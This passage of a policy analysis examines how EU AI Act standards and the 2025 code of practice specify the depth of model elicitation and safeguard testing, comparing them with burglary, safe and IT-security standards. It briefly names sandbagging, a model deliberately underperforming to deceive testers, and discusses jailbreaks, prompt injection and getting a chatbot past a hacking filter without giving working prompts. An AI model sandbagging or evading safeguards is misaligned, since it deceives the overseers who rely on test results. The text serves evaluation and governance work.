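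The heading on acceptance criteria looks more promising, because the draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. But without a set attack budget, a provider could meet a criterion requiring that no attack succeed by putting less effort into the attacks.

The drafters seem to have had more settled material on older attacks than on those against language models. The contents list has separate sub-clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Threats to generative AI share one undivided sub-clause of at most two pages. The definition of an adversarial example requires a small change to a normal input, such as noise added to an image. An elaborate prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules doesn't fit this definition well, although CEN-CENELEC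 separately defines prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions directly or hides them in a document.

Even a strict version of clause 11 would cover only part of elicitation. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 addresses attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It therefore covers an attacker misleading a hiring tool, but not a general-purpose model helping its own user break into a computer network. Checking whether a model can give that help requires a test of the most it can do, like the 40 hacking tasks in the earlier example. Testers in that example used fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability, but the draft's definitions mention fine-tuning only as a way to improve a model or adapt it to a task.

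This scope has changed little since drafting began. The work proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, drew on a May 2022 draft of the Commission's request and the March 2024 text of the Act. It already listed almost the same attacks and included the same limitation to measures "where appropriate".

Some security evaluators plan to take the rules on how hard to test an AI system from Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying IT security, rather than from JTC 21's standards. Presenters at ICCC, a conference on the scheme, proposed using JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18282 to identify the parts of an AI system that need protection. Evaluators would then attack those parts using the vulnerability analysis and penetration testing they already know from Common Criteria.

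### Accuracy and robustness: prEN 18229-2

JTC 21 covers accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, part two of a two-part framework. The first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC lists the first part as a normative reference in the risk management draft, so some or all of its content counts as requirements there.

A minimum amount of testing would be easier to defend for accuracy and ordinary robustness than for resistance to attacks. Tests of accuracy and ordinary robustness mostly check how a system handles problems such as blurred scans or missing data. Testers can sample such cases at random and use statistics to make a reasonable estimate of how many are enough. Random sampling is less suited to attacks, because a skilled person may find in an afternoon a weakness that a thousand random attempts would miss.

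Even so, the European Commission requires specific tools and metrics for accuracy only "where justified". JRC thought it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected more specific requirements in separate standards then being developed for language processing and computer vision. One of those could set a minimum number of test cases before a standard for all high-risk systems does.

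### Standards from ETSI and ISO/IEC

M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC to take relevant work by ETSI, another standards body, into account where appropriate. ETSI's standard on AI security, EN 304 223, requires testing before release, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. System operators are expected to test again before deployment. The tests must examine how a system behaves under misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information, and ETSI encourages companies to use independent testers with relevant expertise. HackerOne, which sells AI security testing and so has an interest in such rules, mentions no minimum number of attempts or hours.

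A rule about who tests and when can still affect how much effort goes into testing. An independent tester may have less reason to stop early than the team that wants to release the product. But the provider usually sets the tester's contract, which limits how long the tester can spend attacking the system.

ETSI's report on security testing also has a chapter on test adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when testing is sufficient. It begins with coverage, which for conventional software can mean the share of the code that ran during the tests. For neural networks, the report bases coverage on activation values, the numbers an input produces inside the network. This would give drafters something to measure other than attempts or hours. However, harmless inputs could produce a wide range of activations without including a single competent attack, so high coverage would not show that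 anyone had tried hard to break the system.

The international series ISO/IEC TS 42119 follows a risk-based approach. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, which belongs to this series, recommends that testers use the risks they have identified to choose test practices and prioritise tests. It applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The JTC 21 draft on risk management takes its definitions of testing and test plan from that older series, so a provider could probably use one set of test documents for both the draft and Part 2.

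Setting priorities by risk is a way to divide up a testing budget, but it doesn't determine the budget's size. A company that can afford ten tests can start with the most dangerous failure, and so can one that can afford a thousand. The next part of the series, on verification and validation analysis, covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour), simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC describes it as guidance, and it was still unpublished in April 2026.

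### Who would choose the figure

If JTC 21 were to set a minimum effort for attack testing, the decision would probably start in its working group 5, which wrote prEN 18282. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, one of the editors is Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group. He founded the *AI Exchange*, a free online guide to AI security run by OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation. OWASP says the 383-page guide helped shape the draft security standard for the AI Act.

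This overlap is useful because practitioners who maintain a constantly changing guide know which attacks currently work. They could update the list of techniques in the guide and leave only the stable requirements to the standard. But M/613's rule against relying on mere references limits this arrangement, and the guide's contents would not themselves carry a presumption of conformity.

A numerical minimum would also directly affect the experts' commercial interests, because companies that sell testing would gain from a high figure and companies that must pay for it would gain from a low one. Their technical judgement may still be sound, but this is a good reason to include people who would gain from neither. The European Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have involved small companies and groups representing society. It also wants public authorities to take part at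 every stage, partly to avoid objections after a standard is finished.

Consumer groups have had at least some access to the drafting. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Such a group would need more specialised knowledge to contribute to an attack budget. To challenge a proposed budget of ten attempts, its experts would need evidence that attacks often succeed on the fiftieth.

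Outsiders would find it hard to follow such an argument because working drafts are confidential. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with technical content, which leaves the committee to choose a figure.

The committee may also want to avoid arguing over whether to require ten or fifty attempts. In 2024 the JRC reported that disagreements over the subjects and scope of new standards had often made consensus difficult and caused delays. Another dispute would add to these difficulties, and the committee can satisfy at least the wording of M/613 by describing a process instead.

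### No request for general-purpose models

By December 2026 the Commission had still not requested standards on general-purpose models. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, and CEN and CENELEC would have to accept any new request before drafting could begin.

In the meantime, developers of these models could use clause 11 of the draft standard prEN 18282 to plan their own security tests, since CEN-CENELEC notes that the standard can also apply to systems outside the high-risk category. This would not give them a presumption of conformity with Article 55, even if the Commission later cited the standard, because the draft supports only the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

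## How the code of practice for general-purpose models states elicitation effort

The Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers elicitation in more detail than any other EU text. It requires providers to use advanced elicitation techniques and to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse a model, but it gives almost no figures for the effort required.

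The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, which they say on artificialintelligenceact.eu took nine months. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way for providers to demonstrate compliance. However, following the code brings no presumption of conformity, and the chapter states that doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

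### What Appendix 3.2 requires

The chapter's testing rules apply when a provider carries out a full risk assessment, which it must do at least before putting a model on the market. The provider also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, between full assessments, and these don't have to follow the elicitation rules.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" for the full assessment. The provider's techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). The appendix gives examples of suitable methods: adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning the model, and prompt engineering. Because these are only examples,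 a provider that skips fine-tuning has not automatically broken the rule.

Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" in the code as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, which they define as the methods that providers of general-purpose models accept as best, so a company that only copies its competitors is not at the state of the art. The Commission's request M/613, for high-risk systems, uses the term in a weaker sense, to mean accepted good practice. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models with that weaker definition, the standard could require less elicitation than the code does while giving providers more legal protection.

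A recital in the chapter allows a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is hard to use for capability tests, because they give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Appendix 3.2 also requires the provider to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its own risk scenario. Its elicitation must also at least match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolding or tools. Expected use covers products that the provider is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own model.

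If the invented company with the 40 practice hacking tasks plans to sell its model inside a coding assistant with a command line, it cannot rely on the first laboratory's test, in which one engineer wrote prompts by hand. If its risk scenario involves a criminal group that fine-tunes models, its testers have to fine-tune the model too.

But the company writes the scenario itself. The chapter requires scenarios to be "appropriate" in number and detail, and does not expressly require the company to specify how many people the criminal group has, how long they work or what they can spend. The company must use state-of-the-art elicitation whoever the misuser is, but choosing a weak group would make the most concrete part of the clause almost worthless.

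The chapter also partly compensates for shallow tests by requiring providers to include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a provider whose threshold is 20 solved tasks might add safeguards once the model solves 14. In principle, a provider that tests less should leave a wider margin, but the chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it.

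### Safeguards, testers and time

Appendix 3.3 covers safeguard tests, which measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when someone attacks them. These differ from capability tests, which measure what a model can do and which testers can run on a version that doesn't refuse requests. The chapter requires testers to use state-of-the-art techniques for safeguard tests as well, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) as examples.

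The depth of a safeguard test depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguard. The provider must test a filter thoroughly if its model solves 27 hacking tasks and only the filter keeps that ability from the public, but can test it more lightly if the model solves almost none of the tasks under serious elicitation. This is a sensible way to divide up effort, but it sets no minimum number of attacks, even for the most important filter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked for measurable safeguard targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and found none in the published policies of the 12 companies it examined.

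Appendix 3.4 concerns the testers and their resources. A testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix suggests three kinds of evidence for this:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a relevant field.

The provider must also give the team adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Computing budgets must be "adequate" and allow long, parallel and repeated runs. The team must also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the scores. All of these requirements affect the result and depend on a judgement about what is adequate.

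Samwald and colleagues give only one figure for testing effort, "at least 20 business days", as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and evaluation methods. The first laboratory's one-day test would be hard to defend against this figure, while the second laboratory's six weeks easily meet it.

The 20-day figure guarantees less effort than it seems to, though. It covers designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so the attack itself might take only a few days. The 20 days are also calendar days, not staff days, so one tester meets the figure as well as ten do, and a week spent waiting for a broken tool to be fixed still counts. Because the period is only an example, a provider could argue that its own evaluation needs less time.

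Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, with adequate time and resources of their own, to test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. One of the two exceptions applies when the provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The provider must then take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

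The other exception applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that the provider has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other change likely to materially increase the risk. An under-elicited benchmark score could exempt a model from the outside test most likely to reveal the under-elicitation. The chapter reduces this danger by requiring the provider to run the benchmarks under the chapter's general rules on model evaluation and to leave a wide margin for measurement error.

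### A budget for the thief but not for the misuser

The part of the chapter on security is much more exact about attackers. A provider must protect the weights of an unreleased model from theft, and must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as operations with all of the following features:

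- a capability roughly comparable to that of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- several months of work, with a total budget of up to €1 million for the operation;
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target company.

If "several months" means three, such a group puts in about 600 person-days. Four testers who spend the 20 business days on an evaluation put in 80 person-days. The two tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the chapter clearly assumes far more effort from the thief than its only time figure would guarantee from a tester.

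The chapter doesn't explain why it quantifies the thief but not the misuser. One likely reason is that the drafters had an established scale for thieves and no equally established one for people who misuse a model. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required security in line with SL3, a level on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. The final chapter mentions RAND's report on securing model weights as relevant guidance, and its definition of the attacker probably comes from that report.

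Theft also varies less than misuse. Anyone who steals a model's weights has to get into the company's systems, so one description of a strong attacker can serve for every model. Misusers differ with the risk, and the chapter requires every provider to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A state propaganda agency, for example, has very different resources from a lone amateur with some biology training. In some loss-of-control scenarios there is no misuser, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

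This explains why the drafters did not write a single definition, but they could have written several. For the cyberattack scenario, they could have defined the misuser as the same ten professionals with the same €1 million. As it stands, a company could protect its weights against that group but assume a much weaker misuser when it tests its model's hacking ability, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why.

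The definition of the thief describes whom the defences must stop, but it does not set a testing budget either. To check those defences, the chapter requires "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" (authorised attacks on the company's own systems), without specifying hours or money. A provider could therefore meet its security goal on paper after a few short exercises. Even where the code describes an attacker in numbers, it does not require anyone to test with that attacker's resources.

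### Numerical indicators in the second draft

The drafters at one stage proposed numbers for elicitation. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) required a "best-in-class" level of elicitation and listed computing and engineering budgets among the means of reaching it. The drafters planned to add key performance indicators, measurable signs that a provider had kept a commitment, and wanted these to be specific and hard to circumvent. They also asked readers what might determine "whether an evaluation was thorough enough".

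Under the second draft of the code, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, providers would, for the most severe risks, roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety research projects. As two potential indicators, the draft listed engineering hours on elicitation equal to 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project for the highest risk tiers, and 33% for lower tiers.

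Suppose the company's engineers spent 10,000 hours getting the best performance out of a model for a commercial coding product. The target for the hacking evaluation would be 7,500 hours if hacking were in the highest tier, and 3,300 if it were in a lower one. The second laboratory's four people, working 40 hours a week for six weeks, spend only 960 hours.

The idea behind the indicator was good. A company has a strong incentive to elicit well when it wants to sell a product, so its commercial work shows how well it can elicit. An authority could also check the ratio without deciding how many hours are enough in general.

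The wording had serious problems, however. It was unclear whether the 75% applied to each evaluation or to all of them together, and for a company with ten evaluations the two readings differ by a factor of ten. It was also not entirely clear whether the comparison was with all the hours on the commercial project or only those spent on elicitation. A company could have lowered its target by splitting its largest project in two. And because the target depended on the company's size, a small developer with a dangerous model would have been required to spend far fewer hours than a large one with the same model.

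The second draft also contained a more practical definition of state-of-the-art elicitation. A provider was assumed to have reached this level if its combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones, including techniques that outsiders had documented and others could reproduce. An official could have applied this definition by comparing a provider's methods with published work. The glossary of the final chapter has only the general definition.

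In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the indicators with stricter reporting commitments. It told readers not to expect any indicators in the final code.

| Version | Required level of elicitation | Numerical indicators |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Best-in-class | None yet, but planned |
| Second draft, December 2024 | State-of-the-art, matching the best-known combination of techniques | 75% and 33% of the engineering hours on the largest non-safety project |
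| Third draft, March 2025 | State-of-the-art testing methods | Removed |
| Final chapter, July 2025 | At least state-of-the-art, matching misusers and expected use | None, though 20 business days serves as an example of enough time |

The drafters gave no detailed reason for the change. When the second draft came out, the European Commission reported that participants had stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as technology evolves. A ratio of engineering hours could have stayed relevant longer than a list of methods as techniques changed, so the need for flexibility doesn't fully explain why the drafters removed the ratio.

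### How companies and campaigners responded

Consultation on the third draft ran from 11 to 30 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on third draft* (2025). The indicators had already been removed by then, and the companies objected mainly to other things.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommends making outside evaluation optional because the AI Act lets providers choose internal or external testing and because there are few qualified evaluators. It also opposes detailed qualification requirements for internal testers, such as a PhD, arguing that no standard yet exists for judging who is competent. It adds that in large companies, researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run.

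The paper argues that a model's provider shouldn't have to evaluate the systems in which others use the model, though it doesn't object to state-of-the-art elicitation as such. This argument conflicts with the second minimum in Appendix 3.2, because matching the expected use means testing with the scaffolding and tools of real products. The final chapter keeps that minimum. It also keeps outside evaluators, with the exceptions described above, and describes the testers' qualifications as indicative.

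Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports an open letter in which twelve digital industry associations called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient, and its reporting duties too cumbersome. The objection to reporting matters for testing depth because the drafters had strengthened reporting to replace numerical indicators.

When the final code appeared, the German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed its simpler text but complained that the testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded. Numerical requirements would have made the duties less vague. But Bitkom also wanted much less bureaucracy, and a minimum number of testing hours would mean more records to keep.

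Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute defended the code in general terms. She compared it to safety standards for car engines, which remove the need to certify every vehicle that uses a given engine. The comparison supports having the developer test a model deeply, since the thousands of companies that build on it are unlikely to repeat the work.

### What providers promise and what the AI Office can check

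Companies' published safety policies show how differently they approach the duty to match misusers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the reviewers scored 12 companies on whether they justify their elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
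| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest because it described several elicitation strategies expertly. Anthropic and Microsoft name some methods but give no quantities. The five lowest-scoring companies show no awareness of the issue in their policies. The reviewers scored written commitments, not actual tests, so a company's testing may be more or less thorough than a score of 0% or 90% suggests.

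The policies are also weak on outside checks. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored highest for letting third parties repeat its evaluations, at 50%, but their involvement was discretionary. Appendix 3.5 therefore requires considerably more of signatories than companies had publicly promised.

A low score does not by itself show a breach of the code, because the code requires only a high-level description of a company's processes in its safety framework, which is the company's general policy. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the chapter, with placeholder sections for companies to fill in. The details of elicitation belong in a separate model report, which the provider sends to the AI Office before release.

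In that report, the provider must explain how it elicited the model and what access and resources its internal and external testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples are useful evidence of effort. For example, if a hacking test consists of short chats in which the model gives up after one error, an official can see that nobody built a proper scaffold, even if the provider claims otherwise in the report's summary.

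The public sees much less. A provider must publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards in general terms, but the chapter doesn't require it to include the number of attempts, the computing budget or the hours of work. An outside researcher who reads that a model "did not reach the threshold" may be unable to tell whether the test resembled the first laboratory's or the second's.

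The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must record why they relied on a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method, and show these records to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore challenge the misuser a provider assumes in its tests, or its testing budget, even though the code sets neither.

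The office can also compare providers. If most reports described fine-tuning and hundreds of attempts per task, a report with three attempts and no fine-tuning would be difficult to defend as state of the art. Over time the office could learn how much effort serious elicitation takes for each kind of risk, which a committee would need to know to set a minimum in a standard. In the first draft, the drafters described the code as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models exist. But the reports are subject to confidentiality rules, so the people drafting such a standard could use the figures only if the office found a way to publish them without identifying the companies.

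## Standards in other fields that fix how hard a tester must attack

The code of practice lets the provider set nearly every amount, but standards in other fields specify how much effort an attacker must make. CEN, one of the two bodies drafting the AI Act standards, has graded doors and windows since at least 1999 by the tools and minutes of work a burglar needs to break in. Certifiers of IT security score the time, skill and equipment an attack needs. EU rules for banks require simulated attacks that last at least twelve weeks.

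### Doors and windows: a tool set and a time limit

EN 1627 sorts doors, windows, grilles and shutters into resistance classes, and EN 1630 describes the test in which a person tries to break in. According to SIST's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the Slovenian edition of EN 1627, the classes correspond to methods burglars currently use. *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from BFH's accredited Swiss laboratory, describes the burglar and tools assumed for each class. SITEC's company overview, *What is burglary resistance?*, lists the times for the higher classes.

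| Class | Assumed burglar | Main tools added | Working time | Maximum total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC 2 | Opportunist with little time | Screwdrivers, pliers, wedges, small saws | 3 min | 15 min |
| RC 3 | Opportunist who knows something about the product | Crowbar, small hammer, hand drill | 5 min | 20 min |
| RC 4 | Experienced, less worried about noise | Heavy hammer, axe, chisels, battery drill | 10 min | 30 min |
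| RC 5 | Very experienced and well prepared | Electric drill, jigsaw, angle grinder with 125 mm disc | 15 min | 40 min |
| RC 6 | Very experienced, takes significant risks | Splitting maul, stronger power tools, grinder with 230 mm disc | 20 min | 50 min |

A class 4 door passes if a tester with an axe and a battery drill cannot make an opening of a set size in ten minutes of working time. Under EN 1630 (SIST, 2021), working time includes only time spent attacking the product and tool changes of under five seconds. Total test time also includes rest, longer tool changes and pauses to decide what to do next.

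The ten-minute attack understates the total effort, because the testers explore the door first. In a draft of EN 1630 from SIST (2009), they try every tool on every area of one specimen, spending at least a quarter of the working time on each area. They then attack the weakest spots of a second specimen with the most effective tools. For a class 4 door with five areas to explore, the preliminary work takes at least twelve and a half minutes, which is longer than the ten-minute attack. The 2021 edition keeps both stages. An AI standard would also need to distinguish exploration from the attack itself, since a working attack prompt may take weeks to find and seconds to use.

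EN 1630 also sets requirements for the testers. According to SIST, the team must have at least two members and know current burglary methods, and its members must be "mentally alert and well-motivated to maintain a sustained burglary attack". The team films the whole test, so a reviewer can see whether the testers tried hard.

The test leaves out some attacks, such as lock picking. In classes 2 to 4 the tester may not break through the glass, which has its own standard. The foreword to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the British edition of EN 1630, reports that the British committee voted against the 2021 standards and appealed against their ratification. The committee objected that the standards missed lock attacks known in the UK and that different testers could not reliably get the same result. British building rules rely on a national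 standard, PAS 24, and other alternatives.

Changing the tools can make a class harder to pass even if the time limit stays the same. *Neue Normenreihe DIN EN 1627 für einbruchhemmende Bauprodukte* (2012), a test engineer's article in holztechnologie, reports that the 2011 revision kept every time limit but changed the tool sets for classes 2, 3 and 6. Class 3 gained a small hand drill, which goes through polycarbonate panes fairly easily, so some emergency-exit doors needed stronger glazing. Older test reports stayed valid indefinitely, so two doors in the same class may have been tested with different tools.

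EVS's entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), lists no EU law that EN 1627 supports. Buyers ask for a class in a contract or building specification, and meeting it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### Safes: a price for each tool

The test for safes, EN 1143-1, works the other way round. The testers keep going until they get in, and the laboratory then calculates what the break-in cost. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 European text, gives the formula:

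V = (t × c) + B

V is the resistance value in resistance units, t is the total working time in minutes, and c is the highest coefficient among the tools used. B is the sum of the fixed values of all those tools. Coefficients range from 5 units per minute for light hand tools to 35 for the heaviest equipment, which testers may use only on strongrooms.

In SIST's *Secure storage units* (2012), the coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes a burglar more likely to be detected, while the fixed value reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry and use, including the knowledge required.

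Suppose a team opens a safe in nine minutes with a powerful hammer drill (coefficient 10, fixed value 25) and a long crowbar (fixed value 7). Leaving aside a few units for drill bits, the result is 9 × 10 + 25 + 7 = 122 units. The drill's coefficient applies to every minute, including those spent on the crowbar. A team using only a short crowbar (coefficient 5, fixed value 5) would need 23 minutes to reach 120 units.

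A safe's grade depends on two results, one for making a hand-sized hole (partial access) and one for opening the safe properly (complete access). SIST's *Secure storage units* (2017), a draft of the current edition, contains these minimums:

| Grade | Partial access | Complete access |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 units | 50 units |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
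| X | 900 | 1,350 |

The safe in the example just reaches the grade III figure for complete access. To reach grade IV, it would have to resist the same tools for almost 15 minutes.

Standards Malaysia requires testers to look for the easiest way into a safe. After studying the safe and its drawings, they must choose the tools and methods they think will give the lowest value. They may try things out beforehand. The limits include a team of two operatives plus a leader, and 250 two-handed hammer blows per attack. A team may abandon an attack once it can't reasonably expect to learn more, for instance because the attack has already reached a higher value than an earlier one. This stopping rule would suit AI testing. If one method gets past a filter after two days of work, there is little reason to spend a month on another to see whether it also works.

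The formula's weak point is its weights, because somebody has to decide that a hammer drill is worth 25 units. The weights are also awkward to revise. In its 2017 draft, the committee proposed updating the tool list, unchanged since the first edition, and acknowledged that people could usually regard safes tested under earlier editions as less secure. The final text, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), keeps the old list almost unchanged and puts the new tools in an additional test called T2. Buyers now have to look for the T2 mark to know whether testers attacked a safe with the new tools.

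EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019) lists "None" under directives or regulations, so this standard gives no presumption of conformity either. It works mainly through insurance. An annex by Standards Malaysia suggests using the recommended insurance amount for each grade as a guide to how much to keep in the safe, and names grade V as the usual requirement for international banks and high-end jewellers. An insurer loses money if a grade is too easy to get, so it has a reason to check that the test is hard enough, and nobody has quite this role for AI models yet.

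EN 1627 and EN 1143-1 are therefore good precedents for drafting an attack budget, but not for getting the Commission to cite one.

### Why a single number is not enough

*Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a paper by the European industry association ESSA, compares more than 50 burglary standards. Its examples are useful, but its preference for the approach of EN 1143-1 is not neutral, because ESSA represents security companies and the paper's author works on such standards.

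UL 291, an American standard for cash machines, has two levels, and both specify 15 minutes of attack. The higher level has a much stronger tool list, and ESSA estimates that it gives at least four times the security of the lower one. A time limit alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the attack is, and neither would a fixed number of attempts on an AI model.

EN 356 is at the other extreme, with no human attacker. A machine swings an axe at security glass, 30 times for one class and 50 for the next. Different laboratories usually get the same result, but the machine does not adjust its blows to the damage as a skilled burglar would. A fixed list of attack prompts has much the same strengths and weaknesses. Any laboratory can run it, but the later prompts stay the same even if the model nearly complied with an earlier one.

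A time limit on a tester's attack also needs a reason. ESSA explains that time-based standards assume an alarm, so a bank can choose a vault door that holds until the guards arrive. An AI provider that monitors its users and closes suspicious accounts has something like an alarm. But if the provider publishes a model's weights, someone can work on misusing a private copy for a year, and there is no response time on which to base a limit on minutes or attempts.

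### IT security: scoring what an attack needs

Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and network devices. A laboratory examines the product for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, and a certification body reviews the work. ISO/IEC 18045 sets out the method, which scores each attack on five factors and adds the scores to get the attack potential required.

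| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
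| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The easiest successful attack determines the result. The requirements for vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN, have five levels. Levels 1 and 2 require resistance to the same strength of attacker but differ in how closely the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities.

| Score of the easiest attack | The product resists attackers with | Highest level it can meet |
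|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rated potential | None |
| 10–13 | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to extract the secret key from a network encryption device. The attack takes three weeks (4 points) and an expert (6). It also needs documents that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), two weeks of access to the device (4) and specialised measuring equipment (4). The total is 21, so the device can meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

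Then somebody leaks the documents and publishes a program that does the analysis. A proficient user (3 points) now needs two days (1) and no secret knowledge (0), but still needs access to the device (4) and the equipment (4). The total falls to 12, so the unchanged device now meets only AVA_VAN.2.

A laboratory can give an attack the points for six months of work without spending six months on it, by carrying out part of the work and estimating the rest. This keeps testing affordable, but it relies on evaluators who have seen many similar attacks. For smart cards, specialist groups maintain their own scoring tables and lists of known attacks.

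Common Criteria has a firmer place in EU law than the burglary standards. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 set up EUCC, a European certification scheme based on Common Criteria that has applied since February 2025. A certificate at the "substantial" level corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and one at the "high" level to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The leak in the example would therefore lower the device's level from "high" to "substantial". Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

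Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to conform with the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers, once the scheme's reference has appeared in the Official Journal. An attack-potential score could therefore gain legal effect through a certificate, even if JTC 21 never put a number into the adversarial testing clause of prEN 18282. This route is not available for the duties of general-purpose models under Article 55.

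### The same five factors applied to an AI model

Suppose an expert spends ten days finding a phrasing that gets a chatbot past its filter on hacking requests. Time scores 2 and expertise 6. The other factors score 0, because anyone can open an account and a laptop is enough. The attack's total is 8, so the chatbot would fail to reach even the lowest level.

If the provider monitors use and closes suspicious accounts, an evaluator might rate the window of opportunity as moderate, which raises the total to 12, enough for the basic rating. Once the expert posts the phrasing online, a layman can paste it in, and the score drops to 4 even with the monitoring. The score correctly reflects that a published attack is a much bigger problem than a private one, but it is a rather volatile basis for a certificate.

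| Factor | Equivalent for an AI model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Days spent developing the attack | Partly: a script can make thousands of attempts within the first day, which scores 0 |
| Expertise | Skill in prompting, fine-tuning and the subject itself | Partly: another AI model can supply some of the skill |
| Knowledge of the product | Details of filters and hidden instructions | Well for safeguards |
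| Window of opportunity | Account checks, usage limits, monitoring | Well for hosted models, not at all for published weights |
| Equipment | Computing, scaffolding, data for fine-tuning | Well, though the points need a finer scale for computing |

None of the five factors measures how often an attack succeeds. A working attack on an encryption device generally yields the key to anyone who repeats it correctly, whereas a prompt used to attack an AI system may succeed once in fifty tries. An evaluator could count the extra tries as time, but fifty tries take a few minutes and add no points. An AI version would need a sixth factor for the number of attempts, or a rule on how often an attack must succeed before it counts.

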